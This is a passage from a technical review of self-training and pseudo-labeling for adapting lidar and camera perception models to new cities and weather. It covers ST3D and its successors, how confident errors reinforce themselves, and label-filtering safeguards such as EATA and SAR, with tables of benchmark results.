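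Suppose the source detector mistakes a clipped hedge on a Karlsruhe street for a car. Random object scaling does not address this mistake, which is unrelated to the size of cars. If the predicted overlap is 0.5, ST3D ignores the box, and the hedge does not affect training. If the predicted overlap rises to 0.65 in the next round, ST3D labels the hedge as a car and trains the detector on it, with augmentations that rotate and resize it.

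If the detector stops reporting the hedge, the bank keeps the label for one more round, ignores it in the second and deletes it in the third. If the detector keeps reporting the hedge, each match resets the count and the bank keeps the highest-scoring label so far, so a later score of 0.4 would not replace the label from the 0.65 round. Voting therefore removes intermittent errors but not those the detector consistently repeats.

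### Which parts of ST3D matter most

The main test adapts SECOND-IoU, a lidar detector with the added overlap branch, from Waymo to KITTI. The table gives average precision for cars in percent, first counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7, then if it is at least 0.5.

| Training | Overlap 0.7 | Overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 27.5 | 89.9 |
| Random object scaling only | 54.7 | 87.3 |
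| ST3D without random object scaling | 34.8 | 92.5 |
| Full ST3D | 61.8 | 89.5 |

A detector trained on KITTI's own labels reached 73.5% under the strict rule, so ST3D closed about three quarters of the gap. But 27 of the 34 points ST3D gained came from random object scaling, which is applied before any pseudo-labels are generated. Self-training added about 7 points, with or without the scaling.

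Under the looser rule, the source model already did well, and full ST3D was no better. The large headline gain therefore comes mostly from tighter-fitting boxes. Self-training raised the score by 2 to 3 points here, but random object scaling lowered it by about as much.

Yang and colleagues also added the parts of the self-training stage one at a time, starting from a model that had been given the average size of KITTI's cars. A developer with only unlabeled data would not know that average.

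| Self-training stage | Overlap 0.7 | Overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.2 | 85.9 |
| Plain self-training | 65.9 | 85.9 |
| With the ignored category | 67.4 | 85.9 |
| With predicted overlap as the score | 70.6 | 90.8 |
| With the memory bank | 72.5 | 93.0 |
| With progressively harder augmentations | 73.4 | 92.4 |

Plain self-training gave the largest gain under the strict rule, followed by the overlap score. Under the looser rule, the overlap score contributed most and plain self-training gave no improvement. Augmentation matters more than the last row suggests, since leaving it out altogether reduced the strict result to 66.7%. The gradual increase in difficulty accounts for only 0.9 points.

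Selecting pseudo-labels more strictly can hurt performance. When the acceptance threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.7, average precision fell from 73.4% to 66.2% because too few labels remained. With both thresholds at 0.25, so that every box above that score became a label, average precision was 68.0%. The best setting balances wrong labels against missing ones. These comparisons relied on KITTI's true labels, so a developer in a new city without labels would have to guess the best setting.

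The direction of transfer also matters. ST3D raised average precision from 17.9% to 54.1% when adapting from nuScenes to KITTI, but only from 17.2% to 20.2% from Waymo to nuScenes, where training on nuScenes labels gives 34.9%. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams instead of 64 and returns about 25,000 points per scene, compared with 160,000 in Waymo. A detector trained on dense data has low confidence in sparse regions, so it produces too few good labels there to learn from.

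### Pedestrians, cyclists and source labels

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D++*, extended the method to pedestrians and cyclists, and found that the overlap score is not the best guide for every class. They sorted boxes by each of the two scores and counted how many were correct, in percent:

| Score range | Cars, by overlap | Cars, by class score | Pedestrians, by overlap | Pedestrians, by class score |
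|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 | 18 | 40 | 11 | 38 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34 | 51 | 38 | 55 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 63 | 66 | 80 | 76 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 90 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 93 | 92 | no boxes | 94 |

At scores above 0.7, the overlap score gives cleaner labels for cars, and the classification score gives cleaner labels for pedestrians. Detectors easily mistake trees and poles for people, so the main uncertainty about a pedestrian box is whether the object is a person.

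The table is also a reliability diagram. For cars, the share of correct boxes is within 7 points of the midpoint of each classification-score range, but 27 points from the midpoint of the lowest overlap-score range. Yet the overlap score was better for choosing car labels, because selection depends on the share of labels above the threshold that are correct, which can be high even when the score is not calibrated.

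ST3D++ combines the two scores. With $p$ for the classification score and $u$ for the predicted overlap, it ranks boxes by

$$o = \phi\,p + (1-\phi)\,u,$$

where $\phi$ lies between 0 and 0.5 depending on the task. In the ablation, this raised average precision for pedestrians from 51.9% to 56.1% and left the result for cars unchanged.

The second change concerns the source data. The self-training stage of ST3D uses only pseudo-labels. ST3D++ puts the labeled source frames back and gives them the same weight as the target frames:

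$$L = L_{\text{source}} + L_{\text{target}}$$

True labels from the source recordings counteract some of the wrong pseudo-labels, and the recordings include correctly labeled versions of the difficult cases, such as poles that resemble pedestrians. Yang and colleagues hoped this would slow the build-up of errors from round to round.

Adding the source data without other changes can make results worse. In the ST3D++ ablation, it lowered the result for cars from 73.4% to 68.1%. Computing the batch normalization statistics separately for source and target frames, while sharing the learned scales and shifts, raised it to 74.6%. Zhang, Zhou and Huang (2024) report a larger drop in *STAL3D*, from 62.6% to 52.3%. They attribute it to the source labels pulling the model back towards the wrong car sizes, and left size out of the loss to prevent this.

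The results below are for adapting from Waymo to KITTI with both changes. A box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for the other classes.

| Training | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 27.5 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| ST3D | 61.8 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| ST3D++ | 65.6 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| Trained on KITTI labels | 73.5 | 41.3 | 60.3 |

ST3D++ detected pedestrians better than the detector trained on true KITTI labels, but so did the unadapted source model. KITTI has 3,712 training frames, compared with more than 158,000 in Waymo, so the KITTI-trained detector is a weak baseline for a class with few examples.

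### Mixed images for segmentation

In segmentation, a pseudo-label has no box to misplace, and the leading methods keep true source labels in the loss from start to finish. Tranheden, Olsson and colleagues set the pattern in *DACS* (2020). Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool developed it further in *DAFormer* (2021), as did Hoyer, Dai and colleagues in *MIC* (2022). One training step runs as follows:

1. A mean teacher gives every pixel of an unlabeled target image a hard label, a single class without probabilities.
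2. The method computes a quality weight $q$, the share of pixels in the image whose confidence exceeds 0.968.
3. It selects half of the classes in a labeled source image, cuts out their pixels and pastes them onto the target image, together with their true labels.
4. The student trains on the source image and on the mixed image.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

With $x_s$ and $y_s$ for the source image and its labels, and $x_m$ and $y_m$ for the mixed image and its $N$ pixel labels, the loss is

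$$L = \ell_{\text{ce}}\bigl(f(x_s), y_s\bigr) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_{\text{ce}}\bigl(f(x_m)_i, y_{m,i}\bigr).$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for pixels pasted from the source and $q$ for all others. A student that began to label everything as road would immediately incur a higher loss on the source image and on every pasted pedestrian. Mixing also places correctly labeled objects in target scenes, so the student has to recognize them against the new background.

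Unlike ST3D, this weighting does not drop uncertain predictions. In an image where 90% of the pixels pass the threshold, a pixel with a confidence of 0.4 still gets 0.9 of full weight. If the teacher is overconfident, the weight $q$ is too high for the whole image. DA-Cal addresses this weakness.

*DAFormer* replaced the older convolutional network with a transformer and trained the student more often on source images with rare classes. *MIC* hides random patches of the target image from the student and trains it to match the labels the teacher produced from the full image. Like the harder augmentations in ST3D, this gives the student a more difficult task than the one that produced the labels.

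DACS reached 52.1% mIoU when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes, compared with 42.3% for *ADVENT*'s entropy term on a similar network. DAFormer reached 68.3% and MIC 75.9%. Stronger networks account for part of this rise, and these figures measure accuracy, not calibration.

Camera-based 3D detection uses a similar scheme. In *UniDA3D* (2026), a teacher labels bad-weather images, a confidence threshold filters its boxes, and the student trains on the remaining boxes and on labeled source images with the same loss.

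### Lidar self-training in 2025 and 2026

Lidar methods improved considerably but unevenly in the four years after ST3D. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) compared them using the same detector. From Waymo to KITTI, the best method reached 73.7%, about the same as the 73.5% of a detector trained on KITTI labels. From Waymo to nuScenes, the best result was 24.6%, still more than 10 points below training on true labels, so most of that gap remained.

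MMAssist addresses the shortage of labels for distant objects. It uses a separate detector to find objects in the camera images, then converts the 2D boxes to 3D using geometry and the lidar points. It adds these boxes to the teacher's labels beyond 30 meters, where a lidar detector misses most objects. The detector trained on the combined labels needs only lidar. For cars between 30 and 60 meters away, average precision rose from 24.6% to 27.9%. Beyond 60 meters, it rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, which is still close to zero.

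This departs from pure self-training because some labels now come from a model with different training data and a different sensor. The second model can label objects that the first never detects, which filtering and voting cannot do.

Other recent work concerns the choice of pseudo-labels. *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) identifies the high share of easy examples as the main reason self-labeling detectors lag behind other methods in traffic scenes. ST3D's augmentations address the same problem. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) replaces fixed thresholds with a trained module that estimates the quality of each box and sets the threshold according to context. The method requires true labels for some of the data.

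A harder test of ST3D came from a competition in which detectors trained on scans from cars had to work on a four-legged robot. In *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tilted the source scans at random to imitate the robot's movements, then applied ST3D. With the detector PV-RCNN++, the tilting raised average precision for cars from 29.4% to 43.9%, and self-training raised it to 54.7%. As with random object scaling, changing the source training helped more than the pseudo-labels did.

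With another detector, PointRCNN, self-training barely changed the result for cars but reduced the result for pedestrians from 41.0% to 27.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their approach suits detectors that, like PV-RCNN++ but unlike PointRCNN, divide space into a grid of small cells. Careful label selection evidently did not keep every detector from getting worse, and only a test with labels showed which one had.

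### Pseudo-labels in rain and snow

Rain and snow scatter laser pulses and hide parts of objects, which makes self-training more necessary but its labels less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested STAL3D by adapting a model from Waymo to KITTI with simulated rain added. Average precision for cars was 23.7% for the source model, 37.6% for ST3D, 42.3% for ST3D++ and 47.6% for STAL3D, which also trains the network to make source and target features indistinguishable. But the test also involved a change of country and sensor, so much of the gain could come from correcting box sizes, as it did in dry conditions.

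Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026), in *WILD SAM*, isolated the weather better by using real recordings from a single dataset, MSU-4S. They trained detectors on labeled summer frames and adapted them to unlabeled rain and snow. The method has three steps:

1. The summer detector labels the real rain or snow frames.
2. If a pseudo-label contains few lidar points (fewer than 50 for a car, or 20 for a pedestrian or bicycle), the method moves those points along their laser rays onto the surface of a well-scanned summer object of the same class.
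3. The detector trains again on the original summer frames, the repaired target frames and summer frames with simulated rain or snow.

The second step changes the data to fit the label instead of removing the label. If the detector has mistaken a hedge for a car and the box holds only 30 points, this step rearranges those points into the shape of a car. The training example is artificial, but its label matches its shape, so it does less to teach the detector that hedges are cars, although it also doesn't teach the detector that the hedge was a mistake.

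Khatounabadi and colleagues tested how much each part contributed, using one detector for each kind of weather. The table gives average precision in percent, with required overlaps of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.25 for bicycles.

| Weather and detector | Training | Cars | Pedestrians | Bicycles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, PV-RCNN++ | Summer only | 20.9 | 40.9 | 2.4 | 21.4 |
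| | With simulated rain | 18.5 | 39.2 | 2.9 | 20.2 |
| | With repaired pseudo-labels | 22.4 | 48.8 | 5.1 | 25.4 |
| | With both | 22.0 | 48.6 | 6.1 | 25.6 |
| Snow, Voxel R-CNN | Summer only | 21.0 | 29.5 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| | With simulated snow | 23.9 | 44.0 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| | With repaired pseudo-labels | 25.0 | 42.7 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| | With both | 25.3 | 43.0 | 25.7 | 31.3 |

Khatounabadi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the pseudo-labels. That holds for the rain test, where simulation alone made the detector worse. In snow, simulation alone gave the best mean, and adding pseudo-labels lowered it slightly. Because the two tests used different detectors, the results do not show whether the weather or the detector explains the difference.

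Pedestrian detection benefited most, gaining 8 points in rain and 13 in snow with both parts of the method. Car detection hardly recovered, since PV-RCNN++ scored 65.3% on cars in summer, lost 44 points in rain, and regained about one of them with the full method. In the example scenes, the adapted detectors find more real objects but also report more false ones, which Khatounabadi and colleagues consider a good exchange for safety. They did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the scores of the additional boxes reflect their lower reliability.

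One comparison weakens the case for taking pseudo-labels from the exact target conditions. Adapting detectors with pseudo-labels from snow improved car detection in rain by 3.3 points for PV-RCNN++ and 4.4 for Voxel R-CNN, while pseudo-labels from rain improved it by only 1.1 and 1.8. Khatounabadi and colleagues take this as a sign that rain and snow affect lidar similarly.

The large drop from summer to winter may not be due to weather alone. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar detectors on two winter datasets and found that average precision rose as snowfall became heavier, even after the falling snow was filtered out. The cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more lidar points, perhaps because the snow on them made them larger and less mirror-like. Recordings from different seasons can also differ in such ways, so the fairest evidence for a self-training method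 is its gain over the source model on the same frames.

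## The case that self-training entrenches errors

Entropy minimization and self-training both train a model to repeat its own predictions. This often raises accuracy, because most predictions are right. But both losses treat confident mistakes and confident correct answers the same way, so training strengthens both.

### How a wrong prediction strengthens itself

Take a detector that gives each candidate object one logit $z$ for "pedestrian" and the probability

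$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The entropy of this prediction is $H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-z$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it changes the logit by $z\,p(1-p)$ times the learning rate. This moves any nonzero logit further from zero. With a hard positive pseudo-label, the loss is $-\log p$, its derivative is $-(1-p)$, and the step is $1-p$. The table compares these steps with those for a true label $y$ (1 for a pedestrian, 0 otherwise) and for a soft label $q$, which is a probability instead of a class.

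| Training signal | Descent step on $z$ |
|---|---|
| True label $y$ | $y-p$ |
| Hard positive pseudo-label | $1-p$ |
| Entropy | $z\,p(1-p)$ |
| Soft label $q$ | $q-p$ |

Only the step for the true label contains $y$. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) makes the same point by noting that $p$ and $1-p$ have equal entropy, so two models that are equally confident in opposite answers have the same loss.

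The entropy step is zero at $z=0$ and peaks at about 0.22 when the confidence is 0.82. Both the entropy step and the hard-label step shrink towards zero as the confidence approaches 1. If the object is not a pedestrian, a true label would give a step of almost $-1$ at such high confidence. Once a model has become certain of a mistake, its own labels on that object therefore barely reinforce the mistake further, but they don't correct it either.

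With several classes, the entropy step on the logit of class $k$ is $p_k(\log p_k + H)$, which is positive only if $p_k$ exceeds $e^{-H}$. For the earlier pixel with probabilities of 0.7 for road, 0.2 for sidewalk and 0.1 for terrain, this threshold is 0.45, so the step raises the logit for road and lowers the other two. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that the logit of the most probable class always increases the most, so an entropy step taken directly on the logits never changes the predicted class.

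A soft label, by contrast, produces a step of zero if it comes from the same model and the same input, because then $q=p$. Training therefore requires a difference between $q$ and $p$. Methods commonly create one by taking $q$ from a teacher with other weights, giving the student an altered version of the image, or sharpening $q$ towards 0 or 1. If a teacher gives 0.9 for the full image and the student gives 0.6 for a partly hidden one, the step is 0.3. This makes the student more consistent with the teacher, but it improves accuracy only if the teacher is right more often than the student.

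### One hundred objects

Suppose 100 candidate objects all have $z=1$, a confidence of 0.73, and 60 of them are pedestrians. The detector labels all 100 as pedestrians, so its accuracy is 60% and its confidence is too high by 0.13. Now let each object's logit take ten steps of size 1 to either fit hard labels or minimize entropy.

| Steps | Accuracy | Confidence, hard labels | Gap | Confidence, entropy | Gap |
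|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Accuracy cannot change, because no logit crosses zero. With hard labels, the average negative log-likelihood rises from 0.71 to 1.07. True labels would have moved the logits the other way, with an average first step of $0.60-0.73=-0.13$.

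The same updates would have improved the calibration of an underconfident detector. If 95 of the 100 objects were pedestrians, the confidence would start 0.22 too low and end 0.03 too low after ten hard-label steps. The updates' effect on calibration therefore depends on how accurate the predictions already are.

In measurements on image classifiers, entropy minimization also raised confidence in incorrect predictions almost as much as in correct ones. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) examines models that match images with text, where adaptation changes only the text prompt. Entropy fell by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for incorrect ones.

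### Shared weights and confidence thresholds

Real updates do not act on one logit at a time. They change weights that all objects share. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of features, $z = w\cdot x$. A hard-label step on object $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the logit of another object $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(1-p_i)\;x_i\cdot x_j .$$

When a model mistakes a hedge for a pedestrian with confidence 0.73 and trains on that label, the error spreads to objects that look similar. If the features of a second hedge have an inner product of 0.8 with those of the first, one gradient step of size 1 raises the second hedge's pedestrian logit by 0.22. Correct labels spread in the same way, so self-training can also fix wrong predictions. The outcome depends on whether an object's features resemble those of correctly or wrongly labeled objects.

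A confidence threshold only partly protects against this. A threshold of 0.9 would at first exclude all 100 objects in the example. But if similar objects already score above 0.9, training on them raises the scores of these 100 until they pass too. The threshold also lets through every mistake that started above it, such as the 75 wrong labels among 500 in the earlier detector example. Filtering by entropy has the same limit, because a confident mistake has low entropy.

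In *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested FixMatch, a self-training method, on classifying photographs of birds, 15% of which were labeled. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and test accuracy dropped rapidly, even though FixMatch kept only pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.95.

### Rare classes and repeated frames

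Driving data make the problem worse because a few classes fill most of every image. In *Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation with Maximum Squares Loss*, Chen, Xue and Cai (2019) found that when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes, accuracy rose almost linearly with a class's average confidence. Classes with more pixels also had higher accuracy. Training on confident predictions therefore mostly reinforces predictions of road, buildings and cars.

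Chen and colleagues add that easy pixels dominate the training because the entropy gradient grows without limit as a prediction approaches certainty. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability $p$, but backpropagation through the logit multiplies it by $p(1-p)$, so the gradient that reaches the weights vanishes near certainty. Easy classes are thus more likely to dominate because they have many pixels than because each pixel has a large gradient.

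The clearest evidence from driving that self-training reinforces its own errors comes from Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*. They adapted a camera detector from Cityscapes to daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and kept boxes with a class confidence above 0.8 as pseudo-labels. Compared with the true boxes, these labels were already poor for trucks, buses and motorcycles at the start of self-training. They were worse after another 20,000 training steps with a mean teacher, when more of the confident "car" boxes lay on trucks and buses, or on no object.

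In a further test, Lavoie and colleagues first trained the detector on labels from a separate detector built on DINOv2, a large image model pre-trained without human labels. After 25,000 steps they switched to labels from the detector's own mean teacher. The table gives mean average precision on BDD100K.

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Mean teacher throughout | 35.3% |
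| Separate model, then mean teacher only | 43.3% at the switch, then falling |
| Separate model, then both in alternation | 47.3% |
| Separate model throughout | 47.8% |

Accuracy fell steadily after the switch, even though the mean teacher started from a much better detector than usual. If the student keeps making a mistake, averaging its weights only delays when the teacher starts making it too. Lavoie and colleagues suspect that confusion between classes causes the decline. Their comparison of the labels is consistent with this but does not separately test it. Self-generated labels were not always worse, however. In fog and snow, and with larger student networks, the teacher derived from the adapted student ended up more accurate than the separate model, which had trained only on source labels.

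Consecutive frames add to the imbalance. At 30 frames per second, a trailer in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames. If the detector misclassifies it as a car each time, all 60 pseudo-labels contain the same mistake and push the shared weights in nearly the same direction. Some of the errors would cancel if the labels came from 60 unrelated objects.

Kang and Guo prove what happens in the extreme case, for image classifiers. If every input in a batch has the same top class $k^*$, the average probability of that class satisfies

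$$\bar p_{k^*} \;\ge\; e^{-L_{\text{ent}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the batch. Once the average entropy is down to 0.1, the shared class must hold at least 90% of the probability. Lowering the entropy further can only squeeze out the other classes. A street scene rarely gives every pixel the same top class, so the result does not transfer directly to segmentation. A detector comes closer to the premise, because almost all of its candidate boxes rank background first.

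### Confirmation bias under controlled conditions

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, and adds that this makes the network harder to change later.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by hiding all but 500 or 4,000 of the labels. The network trained on the labeled images for ten epochs and then predicted soft labels for the rest. It then trained on all the images until epoch 400, replacing the soft labels after every epoch. The loss also included an entropy term, which sharpens predictions, to keep the soft labels from giving too weak a signal.

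Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence. The second includes at least 16 images with true labels in each training batch of 100. The table shows the error rate on validation images.

| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With reserved true labels | 35.1% | 10.9% |
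| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Wrong predictions became much more certain during plain pseudo-labeling, as measured by their distance from an even spread over the classes. Both remedies reduced this certainty.

The effect of pseudo-labels depended on how good the network was before it began to label. Trained on the true labels alone, the same type of network had a test error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labeling therefore seems to have hurt with 500 labels and clearly helped with 4,000, although the comparison is rough because the networks trained on true labels alone also used dropout and stronger image augmentation.

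With 500 labels, mixup and the reserved true labels worked far better together than either did alone. Offline self-training can imitate the reserved labels by keeping labeled source images in the loss, as ST3D++ and DACS do, but those labels come from the old conditions. For adaptation during use, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* that self-training alone did much worse on image classification than a method that matches the features of each predicted class to stored statistics from the source data. They explain that more of the pseudo-labels are wrong from the start when the shift is large.

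### Why entropy minimization helps before it fails

Tent often raises accuracy, which entropy minimization could not do if each update only made existing predictions more extreme. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet photographs with simulated noise. They removed the 45% of images that the model classified correctly at the start and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 points, almost as much as the 12.4 points gained with the full set. It rose by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten most probable.

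This result contradicts the common explanation that Tent works by building on predictions that are already correct. Press and colleagues looked instead at the embeddings, the lists of features the network computes for each image before assigning a class. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted photographs and measured how tightly the embeddings formed separate clusters and how far the cluster centers lay from the average embeddings of the classes on clean images.

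Entropy minimization tightened the clusters of image embeddings in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy rose or fell. Early on, the clusters stayed near the clean class averages, and accuracy rose most where the clustering improved most (a correlation of 0.70). Later, the clusters kept tightening but drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell most where they drifted furthest (a correlation of $-0.79$). The classifier's last layer stays fixed while the embeddings move, so it no longer fits them.

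Shared weights make the early gains possible. A misclassified image of a dog can still lie near other dog images in feature space, and an update that pulls the group together can move it towards the average for clean dog images. Press and colleagues compare the process to a standard clustering algorithm that works when it has a good starting point. In a simulation with a poor starting point, the clusters looked good at first but later merged points from different classes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports a related pattern in medical images. The distribution shift had already merged the clusters of different classes before adaptation began, and entropy minimization reinforced the wrong groups.

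The number of steps before accuracy peaks varied with the data, and the entropy loss does not show when that peak occurs. Press and colleagues note that Tent does not lose accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images, so failure is not inevitable. The drift remains untested on driving models, where every image contains many classes and the network computes features for each pixel or box.

### When self-training provably works

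*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) offers a mathematical counterargument to the claim that self-training entrenches errors. It proves that self-training can follow changing conditions if it starts with few errors and the conditions change in small steps. Its motivating examples include the vision systems of self-driving cars.

Their model is a linear classifier for two classes, with weights of length at most $R$. It starts in a labeled source domain $P_0$ and passes through domains $P_1,\dots,P_T$. In each one it gives hard labels to $n$ unlabeled examples and then retrains on them. The proof measures performance with the ramp loss, which lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for every wrong prediction and falls to 0 for correct predictions that are far enough from the class boundary. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

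- **Separability:** in every domain, some classifier of this kind has a ramp loss of at most $\alpha^*$.
- **Gradual shift:** from one domain to the next, no example of either class moves by more than $\rho$, where $\rho < 1/R$.
- **Constant class shares:** the proportion of each class stays the same.
- **Independent, bounded data:** the examples are independent draws and have an average squared length of at most $B^2$.

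If the source classifier has a loss of at most $\alpha_0\ge\alpha^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss in the last domain satisfies

$$L(P_T) \;\le\; \beta^{\,T+1}\,(\alpha_0 + s_n), \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}.$$

The term $s_n$ is the cost of having only $n$ examples per domain, and it shrinks as $n$ grows:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Bigl(\sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)} + 4BR\Bigr).$$

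The margin $1/R$ is the distance that training is meant to keep between the examples and the boundary. If examples move by less than the margin, those that were at least that far onto the correct side stay on that side, so most new pseudo-labels are correct and retraining restores the margin. If the initial loss is zero and data is unlimited, the loss stays at zero however long the sequence is.

If the initial loss is above zero, the guarantee weakens quickly because $\beta$ is at least 2. Starting from a loss of 1%, with unlimited data and tiny shifts, the bound is 64% after five domains and exceeds 100% after six, which makes it meaningless as a guarantee. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows exponentially, so under these assumptions a tighter bound could only lower the rate of growth. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) improves the analysis of the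 same algorithm. Even when conditions do not change, self-training can double the loss in a single round, while an unadapted model would keep its original loss.

In their experiments, self-training helped much more when the images changed gradually. A network trained on upright handwritten digits had to classify digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Its accuracy was 32% without adaptation, 33% after self-training directly on the rotated digits, and 88% after self-training on gradually increasing angles. When the intermediate sets instead mixed upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones, accuracy was only 34%. Each set still resembled the one before it, but no images had intermediate angles.

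Accuracy also depended on how the model was trained. In another run on the rotated digits, it was 84% with hard labels and regularization, 44% with soft labels, and 46% without regularization. The poor result for soft labels fits the zero gradient derived above. Kumar and colleagues also prove that regularization is necessary. Without a limit on the weights, a classifier can minimize the loss on its own labels by scaling up all its weights. This raises its confidence but leaves every prediction unchanged, as happened with the 100 objects.

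Driving violates most of the theorem's assumptions. Consecutive frames are not independent, so thousands of them can hold far less information than $n$ suggests. The share of pedestrians changes when a car leaves the motorway for a town center. Entering a tunnel changes the images suddenly. On a day of showers, wet and dry roads alternate with little in between, as in the mixed digit sets. At night, a person in dark clothing may be indistinguishable from the background, in which case no classifier has a low loss.

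The requirement that the model start with few errors is also hard to meet. Even the strong segmentation model that Yi and colleagues tested had an mIoU of only 39.5% on ACDC's night images. Nightfall and slowly thickening fog come closest to the gradual case, provided that the vehicle starts adapting when the change begins and the mix of traffic stays about the same.

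## The case for adaptation with safeguards

Kumar and colleagues proved that self-training works under certain conditions, but a vehicle cannot ensure that those conditions hold. Adaptation with safeguards is a middle position between adapting freely and not adapting at all. Its supporters accept that a model will learn from some wrong predictions, but they think adaptation is still worthwhile if the method limits each way those predictions can do lasting damage. Existing safeguards limit which predictions the model learns from, how far its weights move, which parts of a scene count, which saved versions of the model it uses and which updates it keeps. Each stops some errors but not all.

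### Which predictions the model learns from

Tent lowers the entropy of every prediction. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) introduced EATA, which leaves some predictions out, and Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, extended the method and tested it on street scenes. The reason for filtering comes from image classification. On noisy photographs, adapting to images with low entropy helped most, and adding images with very high entropy could make the model worse. EATA therefore gives an input $x$ with entropy $E(x)$ the weight

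$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - E(x)} & \text{if } E(x) < E_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For ImageNet, Tan and colleagues set the cutoff $E_0$ to $0.4 \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the same formula gives 1.18, compared with a maximum possible entropy of 2.94. If the model assigns 0.9 to "pole" and 0.1 to "pedestrian" for a pixel that shows a pedestrian, the entropy is 0.33 and the pixel passes the filter. Its weight is 2.3, while a pixel just below the cutoff has a weight of 1, so this confident mistake has more than twice the influence of a doubtful prediction. The filter also keeps pixels split evenly among three classes, which have an entropy of 1.10.

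A stricter cutoff can lower accuracy. In one timing test, Tan and colleagues lowered the factor from 0.4 to 0.1. Accuracy on noisy photographs was 39.5%, compared with about 50% at the usual cutoff, because the model had too little data left to learn from. For 19 classes, a factor of 0.1 would give a cutoff of 0.29, which would exclude the pixel above but still admit a misclassified pixel with probabilities of 0.95 for the wrong class and 0.05 for another.

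EATA also has a redundancy filter, which skips inputs that would mostly repeat what the model has already learned. It keeps a running average of the predictions it has used and adapts to a new input only if the prediction differs enough from that average, as measured by cosine similarity. On heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 33.4% without filters, 49.6% with the entropy filter and 50.4% with both filters. Backward passes fell from 50,000 to 37,636 and then to 28,168, so the redundancy filter mainly saved computation.

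EATA's redundancy filter compares each prediction with the average of earlier ones, not with the previous frame, so it can miss the repetition between consecutive driving frames, which are nearly identical. If a developer applied it pixel by pixel, the average would consist mostly of road, buildings and sky. The filter would skip many road pixels, which would reduce their dominance, but it would admit most other classes. A trailer that the model mistakes for a car in 60 consecutive frames could therefore pass the filter 60 times.

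*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) combines an entropy filter with a search for flat minima, in a method called SAR. The filter removes high-entropy inputs because they tend to produce large, noisy gradients. For the inputs that remain, SAR minimizes the highest entropy that any small change $\epsilon$ to the weights can produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; E(x;\theta + \epsilon).$$

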